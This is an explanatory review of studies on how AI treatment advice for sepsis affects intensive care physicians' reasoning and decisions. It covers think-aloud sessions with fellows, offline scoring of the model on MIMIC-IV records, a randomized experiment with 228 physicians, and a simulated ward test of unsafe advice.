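The researchers first watched physicians work without the AI. Two of them joined six intensive care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed clinicians afterwards. The clinicians mostly wanted help with complex cases, and their habits varied widely, even within one hospital system. The researchers therefore chose difficult patient cases for the second study and tested a wide range of cues.

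The 25 participants in that study were all fellows, physicians who have finished their general training and are starting to make intensive care decisions on their own. Each considered the same four patients, whom the researchers took from MIMIC-IV and gave invented names.

| Patient | Main difficulty | What the patient's own physicians did |
|---|---|---|
| **Deborah**, 60s | Low blood pressure despite vasopressors, with conflicting signs about whether fluid would help | Gave more than a litre of fluid and added a second vasopressor |
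| **Heather**, 50s | Low blood pressure from sepsis, liver failure or both, and no urine output | Gave up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor |
| **Richard**, 70s | Rising oxygen need, possibly from too much fluid, while on several vasopressors | Gave no fluid and continued the vasopressors |
| **Esther**, 80s | Fluid might leave her needing a ventilator, and she had a new irregular heart rhythm | Gave diuretics and no vasopressor |

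Each fellow saw a different AI interface for each of three patients and no AI for the fourth. They read a short case description and the patient's data, and explained their thinking aloud as if a trainee were shadowing them. The researchers told them that expert clinicians had validated the AI and that it was generally accurate but could make mistakes. If a fellow wanted more information first, the researchers asked what they would recommend without it. Both choices could have affected the results. The first encouraged trust in the AI, and the second kept fellows from responding to uncertainty as they often would, by getting more information, such as from an ultrasound scan.

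Three researchers went through the recordings and noted each hypothesis, uncertainty and plan, what became of it, which cues were on the screen, and whether the AI had clearly influenced it. At least two of them coded each transcript. They sorted the resulting 544 codes by patient, then sorted the codes that involved the AI across all patients. They found eleven patterns of AI influence across four stages of reasoning. After forming a first impression, the fellows considered plans, updated their assessment, accepted or rejected plans, and compared plans, often returning to an earlier stage before deciding.

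### Considering plans, and Richard's diuretics

In the pattern called *considering alternatives*, the physician sees a plan on the screen and considers it. The clearest example is the case of Richard, a patient who had been in intensive care for more than two days. All the AI interfaces used for his case mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these interfaces, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those 12 gave them, while one of the six fellows without AI considered them. One fellow who saw the AI said they would not necessarily have thought of diuretics unless Richard's breathing had got worse. With the option on the screen, the fellow noticed that he had retained a lot of fluid and that his breathing was getting worse, and decided that diuretics were reasonable.

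The paper's appendix follows another fellow through the case. This fellow thought Richard's heart failure and poor kidney function made fluid risky, and planned to give none and to stop one of his two vasopressors. The interactive mortality screen had no estimate for that plan because too few neighbours had received it. The fellow tried other combinations, saw that mortality was lower with diuretics, and decided to give them and keep both vasopressors, no longer feeling any hurry to stop one. Searching for a plan that had an estimate led the fellow to change two parts of the treatment, although the screen had shown no evidence against the original plan.

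The gap between 12 of 19 and one of six is large, but so few fellows worked without AI that it could be due to chance. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this extreme would occur about 7% of the time if the screens had no effect. The researchers also found the pattern by searching the data, which makes a coincidence more likely than that figure suggests. It is unclear whether mentioning diuretics was enough by itself, because some fellows also saw that diuretics were associated with lower mortality, which gave them a reason to choose them beyond the reminder. It is also unknown whether the nine who gave diuretics made the better choice; Richard's own physicians had not given any.

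*Inspiration* is less direct, because something surprising on the screen starts a line of thought that then continues without the screen. One fellow was puzzled to see that stopping both fluids and vasopressors had the best predicted outcome for a patient. The fellow then realised that propofol, a sedative often given to patients on ventilators, might be lowering her blood pressure. If so, her sepsis could be milder than it looked. The fellow still gave some fluid, against the recommendation, but planned to stop treatment if she was improving on her own. Other fellows who were surprised by a recommendation found new reasons to agree with it. They may have understood the case better or talked themselves into following the advice.

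In *second-guessing*, a physician starts to doubt their own plan. One fellow wanted to stop a patient's fluids and give diuretics, saw that "pretty much nobody did that", and looked for other ways to deal with the excess fluid. In four cases, a fellow rejected a plan after learning that few clinicians had chosen it. That is sensible if the plan is rare because it is dangerous, but if it is rare only because most physicians are too cautious, the cue makes the next physician too cautious as well.

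### Updating the assessment, and Deborah's heart

Deborah's blood pressure was low although she was already on vasopressors, and the signs conflicted on whether more fluid would help. The Case Features screen listed her history of heart valve disease as unusual, which would be a reason to be careful with fluid. But her case description included her latest echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which showed no current valve disease. Four of the five fellows who saw the cue spent extra time looking for other evidence about her heart. They decided that the valve disease had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre, and fellows who saw other interfaces were often cautious too.

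The researchers call this *resolving contradictions*. Although the cue suggested less fluid, the fellows who saw it became more willing to give fluid. It made them ask whether Deborah's heart was still diseased, and they found the answer in the scan result in her notes. If the notes hadn't mentioned the scan, the same cue might have led them to withhold fluid from a patient who needed it. Deborah's own physicians at the bedside also made the bolder choice, giving her more than a litre. But the group had only five fellows, so the difference could be due to who happened to be in it.

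The researchers detected no effect from the list of consistent features. They infer that physicians pay most attention to what is unusual about a patient. Intensivists may also learn nothing new from a list of ways in which a patient resembles others.

The other pattern at this stage is *uncertainty calibration*, in which a cue helps the physician decide how much to prioritise gathering information. Heather's screen showed about a 50% chance that she would need vasopressors. One fellow agreed, and proposed quickly giving her a quarter or half a litre of fluid to see how she responded. Moderate risk scores tended to have this effect, which suits the habit of giving a little treatment and watching the response. Extreme scores were more likely to make fellows confident in a plan they already had.

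### Accepting, rejecting and adapting

*Confirmation* was the most common form of agreement. The AI's output matched an assessment or plan the physician already had, and the physician felt more confident. Almost any cue could have this effect, including a risk score, a recommendation or a report of what other clinicians had done. One fellow was reassured that most clinicians had also withheld fluid. The treatment stays the same in such cases, but the confidence may not be justified, because if a plan is a common mistake, the records will show many physicians making it.

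*Acceptance*, where a physician with no plan yet adopts the one on the screen, is stronger and was less frequent. All six fellows who saw the Treatment Recommendation screen for Richard accepted its advice to stop his second vasopressor. However, most fellows, whichever screen they saw, had assessed him in a way that supported stopping it, so some of the six would probably have done the same without the advice. Schemmer and colleagues' method of recording a first decision before showing the advice would have helped to show how many. Fellows rarely accepted information that conflicted with their first assessment, and only after a surprise had led them to a new one.

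Fellows also rejected many of the AI's plans. Often they reasoned no further, but in a *justified rejection*, explaining what was wrong with the plan advanced their own reasoning. One fellow disagreed with a screen that favoured giving Heather neither fluids nor vasopressors, suggesting that she might have hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease, and would therefore need a higher blood pressure. That is a specific idea a physician could check. But people can also justify a plan they simply prefer, and a transcript doesn't always show which has happened.

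The researchers also saw *adaptation*, the partial move towards advice described earlier. When the AI recommended a second vasopressor for Deborah, many fellows agreed that she might need one eventually but did not want to start it yet. One fellow would have given fluid first and added the drug only if Deborah did not respond. The program could not have suggested this, because none of its twelve plans made one treatment depend on the result of another. Adaptation resembles the negotiation in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, but that earlier study classified each participant by their overall behaviour, while the newer one identifies adaptation in individual thoughts.

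The same model also produced conflicting cues for Deborah. Some fellows saw that the most favourable plan was to give neither fluids nor vasopressors, while others saw a recommendation to add a vasopressor. The interfaces used different outcomes, so the plan with the lowest risk of later vasopressor use was not necessarily the one with the lowest risk of death. A physician who sees only one of these screens cannot know that another would have favoured a different plan.

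### Comparing plans

Some fellows had several plausible plans in mind and used the AI to choose between them. The researchers call this *plan preference*, and they saw the most detailed reasoning at this stage. The fellow who tried out combinations for Richard and chose the one with lower mortality was doing this. Fellows sometimes also chose a plan based on how common it was. Many were torn between fluids and vasopressors for Esther, and all those who saw that most clinicians had not given vasopressors gave her fluids.

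That conclusion does not follow from the cue, because most clinicians may have given similar patients neither vasopressors nor fluids. Esther's physicians avoided vasopressors and gave her diuretics. Their choice may not have been the best one, but it shows that fluids and vasopressors were not the only options. The cue narrowed the fellows' choice between those two treatments, when a plan with neither also deserved consideration.

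The last pattern, *acknowledging equipoise*, appeared when the AI showed no meaningful difference between plans. Some fellows were relieved to see that the vasopressor options for Deborah had no significant effect on mortality, and chose what they would usually do. Others saw that clinicians had no consensus and took this to mean there was probably no single right answer. If so, knowing this could save a physician from searching for a best plan that doesn't exist.

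With so few neighbours, however, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the plans are equally good. Suppose 50 of a patient's neighbours received one vasopressor and ten died, while the other 50 received two and 15 died. Mortality would be 20% with one vasopressor and 30% with two. That difference would matter greatly if real, but it is far from statistically significant, so the screen would show no difference. A fellow who then concluded, as one did for Deborah, that "you could have done anything here" would be inferring more than the data support.

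### How strong is the evidence?

Some of these patterns have stronger support than others. For Richard's diuretics and Deborah's fluid, the researchers could compare fellows who saw the cue with fellows who had no AI. Most of the other patterns depend on what the fellows said while they worked and how the researchers interpreted it, and people don't always know what influenced them. In Richard's case, the fellows' accounts of the AI's role differed, so the researchers inferred its influence from the overall pattern of decisions. For the confirmation pattern, they relied on the fellows' accounts and left out those who agreed with the AI but denied that it had affected them. Both choices are reasonable, but the difference makes it hard to compare how often the patterns occurred.

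The effects are also hard to attribute to particular cues. Every interface except the two simple risk scores combined at least two cues, so a physician who saw a recommended plan might have responded to the fact that it was shown, its place at the top or the mortality figure behind it. Each interface appeared with only two of the four patients, and each pairing produced only five or six decisions. The researchers suggest removing cues from the same system one at a time and measuring what changes. Until someone does this, the study is stronger evidence that different screens affect reasoning differently than that any one cue is linked to a particular pattern of reasoning.

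The researchers chose fellows partly because they are more likely than senior physicians to benefit from help with complex cases. An intensivist with 20 years' experience may think of diuretics for Richard without any prompt, in which case mentioning them would change nothing. Explaining every step aloud may also have made the fellows reason more carefully than they would on a busy ward, particularly for justified rejection, which depends on stopping to say why the advice is wrong.

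The study's main limitation is that it did not measure whether the fellows' decisions were good. Considering alternatives helps when the physician has overlooked the right treatment, but it can do harm if the screen draws her attention to a worse one. The fellows said which cues they found useful, and Sivaraman and colleagues offer a procedure for designing screens around desirable patterns, but neither is evidence that patients would receive better treatment. The researchers tested decision quality only later, in the randomised experiment with 228 physicians.

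### Why studies of explanations disagree

The framework may still help to explain why researchers have found conflicting results on whether feature-based or example-based AI explanations lead to better decisions. A feature-based explanation shows which parts of the data contributed to a prediction, such as a patient's age or one area of an X-ray. An example-based explanation shows similar past cases.

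Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that people made better decisions with example-based explanations than with feature-based ones. Their 26 participants were not clinicians, and most had experience with machine learning. Some judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the rest guessed a person's profession from a biography. They worked through 16 cases alone and then again with AI predictions, six of which were wrong. Feature-based explanations increased overreliance and did not improve participants' decisions. With examples, the participants did better than either they or the AI had done alone.

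Sivaraman and colleagues compare Chen and colleagues' experiment with one on chest X-rays that reached the opposite conclusion. In the X-ray experiment, physicians diagnosed more accurately when the AI marked the important area of the image than when it showed a similar image. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that the labels "feature-based" and "example-based" hide the cues participants saw. Chen and colleagues showed examples in pairs, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer, so participants could see where the AI had been wrong on similar cases. The X-ray experiment showed only one example. Its feature-based explanation drew attention to one place, as the unusual-features cue did with Deborah's heart valve, while Chen and colleagues' version presented many features at once.

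The point about examples is persuasive. Chen and colleagues calculated that copying the true answers of the similar cases would have been right only 63% of the time for incomes and 60% for professions. Participants therefore had to reason about the examples to benefit from them, and the AI's past mistakes gave them something to reason about. The point about features is weaker. Sivaraman and colleagues write that Chen and colleagues' display gave all features equal visual weight, but the display used longer bars or darker shading for the more important ones. The number of features is a more convincing difference. One of Chen and colleagues' participants described scanning the coloured words in a biography instead of reading it, so the highlighting may have replaced the participant's own first impression.

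The AI was also wrong more often in Chen and colleagues' experiment (six of 16 cases) than in the X-ray experiment (two of eight). In the X-ray experiment, marking the image improved accuracy only when the advice was right. A higher error rate favors displays that help people notice mistakes over those that make them quicker to agree. This could explain part of the disagreement between the experiments even if the number of examples and features made no difference.

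Newer work also suggests that the form of an explanation matters. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, reports that radiologists using a large language model, an AI that writes text, diagnosed most accurately when it set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a format familiar from their own work. To find out which cues are responsible, researchers would have to vary one element at a time while keeping the advice and its error rate the same, for example by showing one similar patient or two, with or without the outcome.

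## Does AI advice improve treatment decisions in difficult sepsis cases?

The think-aloud sessions showed that AI information can change what a fellow considers, but they did not show whether the patient would have been better off. Sivaraman and colleagues addressed that question in two further tests of the same model, published in October 2026. They first scored its recommendations against old patient records, then showed its advice to experienced critical care physicians who were deciding how to treat six difficult cases. On the records, the model did better than the patients' own physicians overall, but not in some kinds of complex cases. In the six difficult cases, its first choice was usually not the best plan, so the second test mainly measured what physicians do with imperfect advice.

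### Scoring the program on old records

The records came from 6,928 patients in the MIMIC-IV database whose data the researchers had held out of the model's training. Nobody knows how these patients would have fared under the program's plans. Weighted importance sampling estimates this by giving extra weight to patients whose real treatment matched the program's advice. If those patients did well, the program's policy gets a high value. The AI Clinician's developers used a related method.

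A patient's weight builds up over the stay. For patient $i$ at four-hour block $j$, it is

$$\rho_i^{\,j}=\prod_{k=0}^{j}\frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_i^k\mid x_i^k)}{\pi_{\text{phys}}(a_i^k\mid x_i^k)}$$

Here $a_i^k$ is the treatment the patient received in block $k$, and $x_i^k$ is the patient's condition at the time. The top of each fraction is the probability that the program's policy would choose that treatment, and the bottom is the probability that physicians would. The program recommends a single plan, so the researchers gave that plan a probability just under 1 and divided the remainder among the other eleven. Otherwise, one treatment that differed from the program's plan would remove the rest of the patient's stay from the calculation. They estimated the physicians' probabilities with a separate model.

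Suppose two patients each receive treatments that physicians choose half the time in such cases, and the program's policy gives its preferred plan a probability of 0.95. The first patient's treatment matches the program's advice in two blocks in a row, so the weight is (0.95 / 0.5) × (0.95 / 0.5), or about 3.6. The second patient's treatment matches in the first block but not in the second, where its probability under the program's policy is only 0.05 / 11, so the weight falls to about 0.02. After the second block, the first patient counts about 200 times as much as the second.

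The value of the policy is a weighted average over all patients and blocks:

$$\hat V_{\text{AI}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\rho_i^{\,j}\,G_i^{\,j}}{\sum_i\sum_j\rho_i^{\,j}}$$

$G_i^{\,j}$ is the total reward from block $j$ to the end of the stay, with later rewards counting slightly less. The rewards come from *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021). The reward was +15 if the patient survived and −15 if the patient died. Smaller rewards depended on changes in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. Each point of worsening subtracted 0.125, and each point of improvement added 0.125. For the physicians' own policy, every weight is 1, so the formula gives an ordinary average.

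The program's policy scored 2.97 more than the physicians' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

### What the score can support

Survival and death are 30 points apart on this scale. If the 2.97-point difference came entirely from survival, it would mean about ten more survivors per 100 patients. That is hard to believe because the program chose the same fluid plan as the physicians 67.6% of the time and the same vasopressor plan 90.5% of the time. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), which scored other sepsis policies on old records, explicitly does not treat such values as treatment effects or changes in mortality.

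One reason for caution is that a handful of patients can dominate the average. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of patient $i$. If all the weights are equal, this is simply the number of patients. If one patient has nearly all the weight, it is close to 1. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, which used 500 test patients, it was 1.0 for one of the learned policies and also for a policy that chose treatments at random. The problem isn't limited to intensive care. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after stroke, reports an effective sample of 93.6 out of 44,894 patients.

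Sivaraman and colleagues capped the largest 0.1% of their weights, which makes the weights vary less, but they did not report an effective sample size. Sun and Tang did report one for their sepsis policies. The program's frequent agreement with physicians also reduces variation in the weights, but the agreement has to last over consecutive blocks. If the program and the physicians agreed on fluids in 67.6% of blocks, independently from one block to the next, only 2% of patients would match for ten blocks (40 hours) in a row.

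The formula also doesn't quite measure what would happen if the program made every decision. The weight at each block depends on treatment up to that point, but the reward includes everything that happened afterwards, when the physicians may have chosen differently from the program. The weights also can't correct for anything the physicians noticed but did not record.

Gottesman and colleagues had already used weighted methods to compare four sepsis policies, including one that treated patients at random and one that never treated them. The four median estimates were fairly close and the ranges wide, so it was hard to tell which policy was best. Even while defending the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues called evaluating a policy from old records "a very difficult problem". The gain of 2.97 is therefore a reason to test the program further, but weak evidence that it would save lives.

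### Where the advantage disappears

An average over all patients includes many whose treatment is fairly obvious, so the researchers defined complexity in four ways and repeated the calculation for each definition. A patient counted as complex if the definition applied in at least a fifth of the blocks.

| Kind of complex case | Patients | Program's value minus physicians' (95% CI) | Difference from other patients |
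|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal results in at least five of eight groups, such as kidney and liver function** | 1,465 | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) | −6.00 (p = 0.026) |
| **Plausible plans that differ widely** | 2,767 | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) | −4.83 (p = 0.026) |
| **Four or more plausible plans** | 1,104 | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) | −4.78 (p = 0.09) |
| **Severe organ failure (SOFA of 10 or more)** | 1,819 | 2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) | −0.14 (p = 0.94) |

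The program's advantage was significantly smaller in the first two groups than in other patients, and the estimates for both groups were below zero. These results show that its overall advantage doesn't carry over to these patients. However, all the intervals in the third column include zero, so the results don't show that the program was worse than physicians in any group.

Surprisingly, the program's estimated advantage for patients with severe organ failure was close to the overall figure. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that its advice gets worse with complexity rather than severity. This fits how the program works. A very ill patient can still resemble many patients in the database who received similar treatment. When several organs are abnormal and the plausible plans range from diuretics to more fluid, similar patients will have received different treatments, and the recommendation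 depends on small differences in mortality among them.

The same comparison shows that accuracy in predicting death is a poor guide to the quality of treatment advice. The model predicted death least accurately among patients with severe organ failure, where its AUROC fell from 0.742 to 0.679, yet its treatment advice seemed no worse for these patients. Among patients with four or more plausible plans, its advice was worse than usual even though it predicted death as well as usual (AUROC 0.746).

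### Six patients, 228 physicians and three kinds of advice

The researchers then tested the advice on the cases where it was likely to be weakest. In late 2025, 247 American critical care physicians took part in an online experiment, and 228 gave complete responses. They were far more experienced than the fellows in the think-aloud study. More than 90% had at least five years' experience in intensive care, and 78% rated themselves experts in treating sepsis.

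Four of the six cases, Deborah, Heather, Richard and Esther, came from the earlier study. The researchers added Margaret, a previously healthy 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, and Mike, a 51-year-old man with advanced pancreatic cancer whose blood pressure was falling despite three litres of fluid overnight. For each patient, physicians chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. Twelve of these were the combinations of fluid and vasopressors that the program could recommend. The others were conditional, such as giving less than a litre of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't work.

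The expert panel, five critical care physicians with 15 to 22 years' experience, had rated each plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the program's advice. For 28 of the 88 plans, their ratings were more than three points apart, so they discussed the plan and agreed on a score. For the rest, the researchers used the median rating. The one to four plans with the highest score for each patient counted as optimal.

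The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one kind of advice:

- **Recommended treatment** showed the plan with the lowest estimated mortality among similar patients.
- **Options to consider** showed the two or three plans with the lowest mortality, including the recommended one.
- **Options to avoid** showed between one and three plans with the highest mortality.

Earlier research had suggested that less prescriptive advice would reduce overreliance, because physicians would still have to make the choice themselves. Each physician completed four randomly chosen cases and could then do the remaining two. Each saw advice on all but one case, also chosen at random, so the 225 unaided decisions used for comparison came from the same physicians as the aided ones. Physicians took a median of 106 seconds per case.

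### How often physicians chose the best plan

| | Optimal choices | If physicians had always followed the advice | Odds ratio against unaided physicians (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unaided** | 47.1% | – | – |
| **Recommended treatment** | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (1.10 to 2.58), p = 0.077 |
| **Options to consider** | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (0.72 to 1.63), p = 0.98 |
| **Options to avoid** | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (0.54 to 1.22), p = 0.74 |

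No kind of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than physicians made unaided. The recommended treatment came closest to a significant difference. Its confidence interval excludes 1, which would usually indicate significance, but after the researchers corrected the p-values for making several comparisons, the difference could still plausibly be due to chance. The study may also have been too small to settle the question, because it was designed to detect an odds ratio of 1.8 or more and could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

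The significant difference was between two kinds of advice. Physicians who saw the recommended treatment made optimal choices more often than those who saw options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12, p = 0.002). This shows that the form of the advice matters, but it doesn't show that either form is better than no advice. About a third of the 13.4-percentage-point gap between the groups comes from physicians who saw options to avoid doing worse than unaided physicians.

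Sivaraman and colleagues also stress that physicians did much better with the single recommendation (56.3%) than they would have done by always following it (31.8%). The second figure implies that the program's first choice was optimal in about two of the six cases. But unaided physicians (47.1%) also did much better than the program. More than half of the gap therefore reflects what physicians could already do, and only the remaining 9.2 points could be an effect of the advice. The experiment doesn't establish complementary performance, because physicians with the program clearly did better than the program alone but may not have done better than unaided physicians.

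### Advice adaptation on a grid of plans

The advice was mostly poor, so even a possible improvement needs explaining. If physicians had only accepted or rejected it, accepting a poor recommendation could not have produced an optimal choice, and rejecting one would have left their decisions roughly unchanged. The researchers therefore looked at how close each choice was to the recommendation.

They arranged the plans on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. A plan the program showed is "mentioned". A plan is "adjacent" if it matches a mentioned plan on one side of the grid and is one step away on the other. All the rest are "other". If the program recommended one vasopressor and no fluid for the man with pneumonia, its twelve plans would look like this:

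| | Diuretics | No fluid | Up to 1 litre | More than 1 litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No vasopressor** | Other | Adjacent | Other | Other |
| **One vasopressor** | Adjacent | **Mentioned** | Adjacent | Other |
| **Several vasopressors** | Other | Adjacent | Other | Other |

A physician might plan to give more than a litre of fluid and one vasopressor, then cut the fluid to half a litre after seeing this recommendation. This change from an "other" plan to an adjacent one is advice adaptation.

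In one real example, Margaret had a mean arterial pressure of 61 and a fast heart rate, and had received only one litre of fluid, all of which favoured giving more. But she was slightly breathless, with faint crackles at the base of her lungs, and her laboratory results weren't back yet. One option was to give some fluid and start a vasopressor only if she didn't respond. Physicians who saw the recommended treatment chose this kind of conditional plan 24 percentage points more often than unaided physicians.

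The researchers give this conditional plan, which the program could not have proposed, as an example of an adjacent plan. The program must therefore have recommended the same amount of fluid, but with a fixed instruction about the vasopressor. Physicians who moved to the conditional plan accepted the advice on fluid and based their vasopressor decision on Margaret's response. The researchers saw this tendency in other cases too, and suggest that physicians were more willing to accept advice about fluid because the right amount is less certain.

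The direction of the change depends on the case. For Deborah, who was already on norepinephrine, physicians shown the recommended treatment became 18 percentage points more likely to add a vasopressor and withhold fluid. The fellows Sivaraman and colleagues observed earlier tended instead to give her fluid first.

### Good advice, poor advice and overreliance

Adapting advice would be most useful if physicians changed poor advice and accepted good advice as given. The researchers rated the advice on each case as good or poor by how often following it would have led to an optimal choice. They compared physicians who saw the recommended treatment with physicians who had no advice.

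| Choice | Unaided | With recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended plan, all cases** | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| **Adjacent plan, all cases** | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| **Adjacent plan, good advice** | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| **Adjacent plan, poor advice** | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The first row shows a sign of overreliance. Physicians were more than three times as likely to choose a plan when the program recommended it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The recommendation led some physicians to choose plans that the panel thought inferior and that few would have chosen on their own.

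The pattern for adjacent plans is more encouraging. Compared with unaided physicians, those given good advice chose adjacent plans much less often, presumably because many had moved to the recommended plan, while those given poor advice chose them more often (p < 0.001 for the difference between the two changes). With poor advice, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Physicians who moved towards a poor recommendation but chose a plan adjacent to it often ended up with a good plan.

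Neither of the other two kinds of advice produced this pattern. When given options to consider, physicians chose one of the mentioned plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% when unaided. When the options were poor, the share choosing one of them rose from 1.8% to 17.8%, and physicians did not shift similarly toward adjacent plans. Several physicians complained that the options contradicted one another, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

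Correct warnings about which plans to avoid made little difference, because physicians rarely chose those plans anyway (5.2% unaided and 5.0% with the advice). When the program mistakenly warned against a good plan, the share choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Following a mistaken warning is also overreliance, and it is harder to notice because the physician never sees how the rejected plan would have worked.

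Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation was simple enough to let physicians think about the patient, while the longer lists made them think about the program. The physicians' comments support this a little, since seven wrote that the advice made them think harder or reassess the case, and five of the seven had seen the single recommendation. In a questionnaire after each case, physicians in that group were also more likely to report that the advice had made them doubt their plan. However, they were also more likely to report that it had given them their initial plan, so the single recommendation may have encouraged overreliance as much as reflection. The difference in optimal choices between one recommendation and several options was not significant (p = 0.14), so the case for showing only one plan is still weak.

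### Did physicians really adapt the advice?

The researchers inferred adaptation by comparing groups, because they showed the advice from the start and did not record physicians' first decisions. A third of unaided decisions were already adjacent to a recommendation those physicians had never seen, and the share was the same among physicians who had seen it. The argument for adaptation therefore depends entirely on the contrast between good and poor advice. Most of that contrast comes from a 27-point fall in the share of adjacent decisions when the advice was good. The share rose 13 points when the advice was poor, which would show physicians improving bad advice, but this rise was not significant by itself (p = 0.09).

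The value of stopping one step short of the program's advice also depends on where the best plan lies. In these cases, it was often next to the poor recommendation. If the program had instead recommended diuretics for a patient who needed two litres of fluid, a physician who stopped one step short of that advice would still have chosen the wrong plan. The experiment had only six cases, and the advice was poor in only some of them, so it can't show how often a bad recommendation is close enough to a good plan to be useful. The figures for single cases are even less certain, since each is based on an average of fewer than 40 unaided decisions.

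The researchers acknowledge that they added the analysis of adjacent plans after collecting the data, to explain the main result. Exploratory analysis is a normal way to find an explanation, but they could have divided the grid in other ways or found another pattern that fitted the result equally well. The think-aloud sessions make adaptation more believable, because fellows described it as they did it. A new experiment that specified the analysis in advance would be a much stronger test.

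The main result looks weaker in the analysis the researchers originally planned. Their preregistration, a public record of the intended analysis, specified a comparison of scores across the whole scale from 1 to 7, but they used the share of optimal choices instead because it is easier to interpret. In the original analysis, showing the recommended treatment still led to better scores than showing options to avoid, but the odds ratio fell from 2.08 to 1.46 and the p-value was 0.049, barely below the usual threshold. Compared with unaided physicians, the odds ratio was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.67). The recommendation may have helped physicians find the best plan more than it improved their choices in general.

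A supplementary analysis gives a more favourable result. It counted a plan as good enough if it had the top score for the case or at least 6 out of 7. After adjustment for the quality of the advice, physicians shown the recommended treatment were significantly more likely than unaided physicians to produce a good enough plan (odds ratio 2.26, p = 0.008). Without the adjustment, the odds ratio was 1.47 and its confidence interval included 1. The unadjusted figure is more relevant to a hospital, because its physicians would receive the program's bad advice as well as its good advice.

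All these results judge decisions by the panel's ratings, not by patient survival. The panel found some cases hard too, and the cases of Deborah, Richard and Esther needed the most discussion. For at least one patient, the best plan scored only 5, so the panel thought it only somewhat likely to help. Counting only the top score as optimal also treats a plan rated one point lower the same as a plan likely to do harm. The preregistered analysis avoids this, which is a good reason to give its smaller effects more weight.

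Physicians could choose conditional plans from the list, but the program could not propose them, which complicates the comparison between the two. Where the panel preferred to give fluid and wait for the response, the program could not have been right, however good its estimates were. A version that could propose such plans might have scored more than 31.8%. Physicians who chose a conditional plan for Margaret may have been correcting the program's advice, or doing what many intensivists do anyway when they are unsure.

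## Do physicians notice when AI advice is wrong?

The poor advice in the six difficult cases was rarely absurd, and a plan one step away from it was often good. AI advice can also be wrong in ways any intensivist should recognise, such as a large increase in norepinephrine for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Festor and colleagues, the Imperial College London group behind the simulated ward mentioned earlier, tested whether physicians would stop this kind of advice, and most did. In other experiments, most of them outside intensive care, physicians followed wrong advice much more readily.

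### A ward round with a mannequin

The researchers set up a room like one in an intensive care unit, with a mannequin that physicians could examine, a monitor with live vital signs, a paper chart and a handover note. A member of the research team played the nurse and gave standard answers to questions. A separate screen showed advice presented as an AI's, but the researchers had written every recommendation themselves. They told the physicians that the system had done well on old records but that nobody had evaluated it prospectively.

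Each of the 38 physicians saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they made an assessment, chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. Then they saw the AI's advice and answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The last question matters because a physician can prefer a different dose without thinking the recommended one is dangerous.

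Four of the six recommendations were safe. The first was always safe, so that physicians could build some trust. The two unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses. For example, the advice for one patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure was to increase the vasopressor dramatically.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract also counts physicians who let the advice stand but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior physician would most likely have rejected the advice. They are probably right, but a senior physician isn't always free at night. Physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, about six of them without asking for help.

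Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The second figure is as important as the first, because a physician who stopped every recommendation would have caught every dangerous dose. The gap between the two shows that physicians could tell extreme advice from ordinary advice. It doesn't show that they rejected good advice 29% of the time, because "safe" meant only that the doses were not extreme, and physicians given identical information had chosen widely different doses before they saw any advice.

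Advice could also influence physicians who stopped it. Physicians changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 cases. They changed norepinephrine by an average of 0.01 micrograms per kilogram per minute after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. If a physician had planned to give 0.10, an increase of 0.08 would nearly double the dose. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have caught many of these changes.

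### Where physicians looked and whom they asked

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 960 times after unsafe advice, compared with 700 after safe advice. They did not look more at the AI's explanations after unsafe advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) explores this finding further. Nor did they look more at the chart, the monitor or the patient, and Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that they went back to these sources to work out why the advice might be unsafe.

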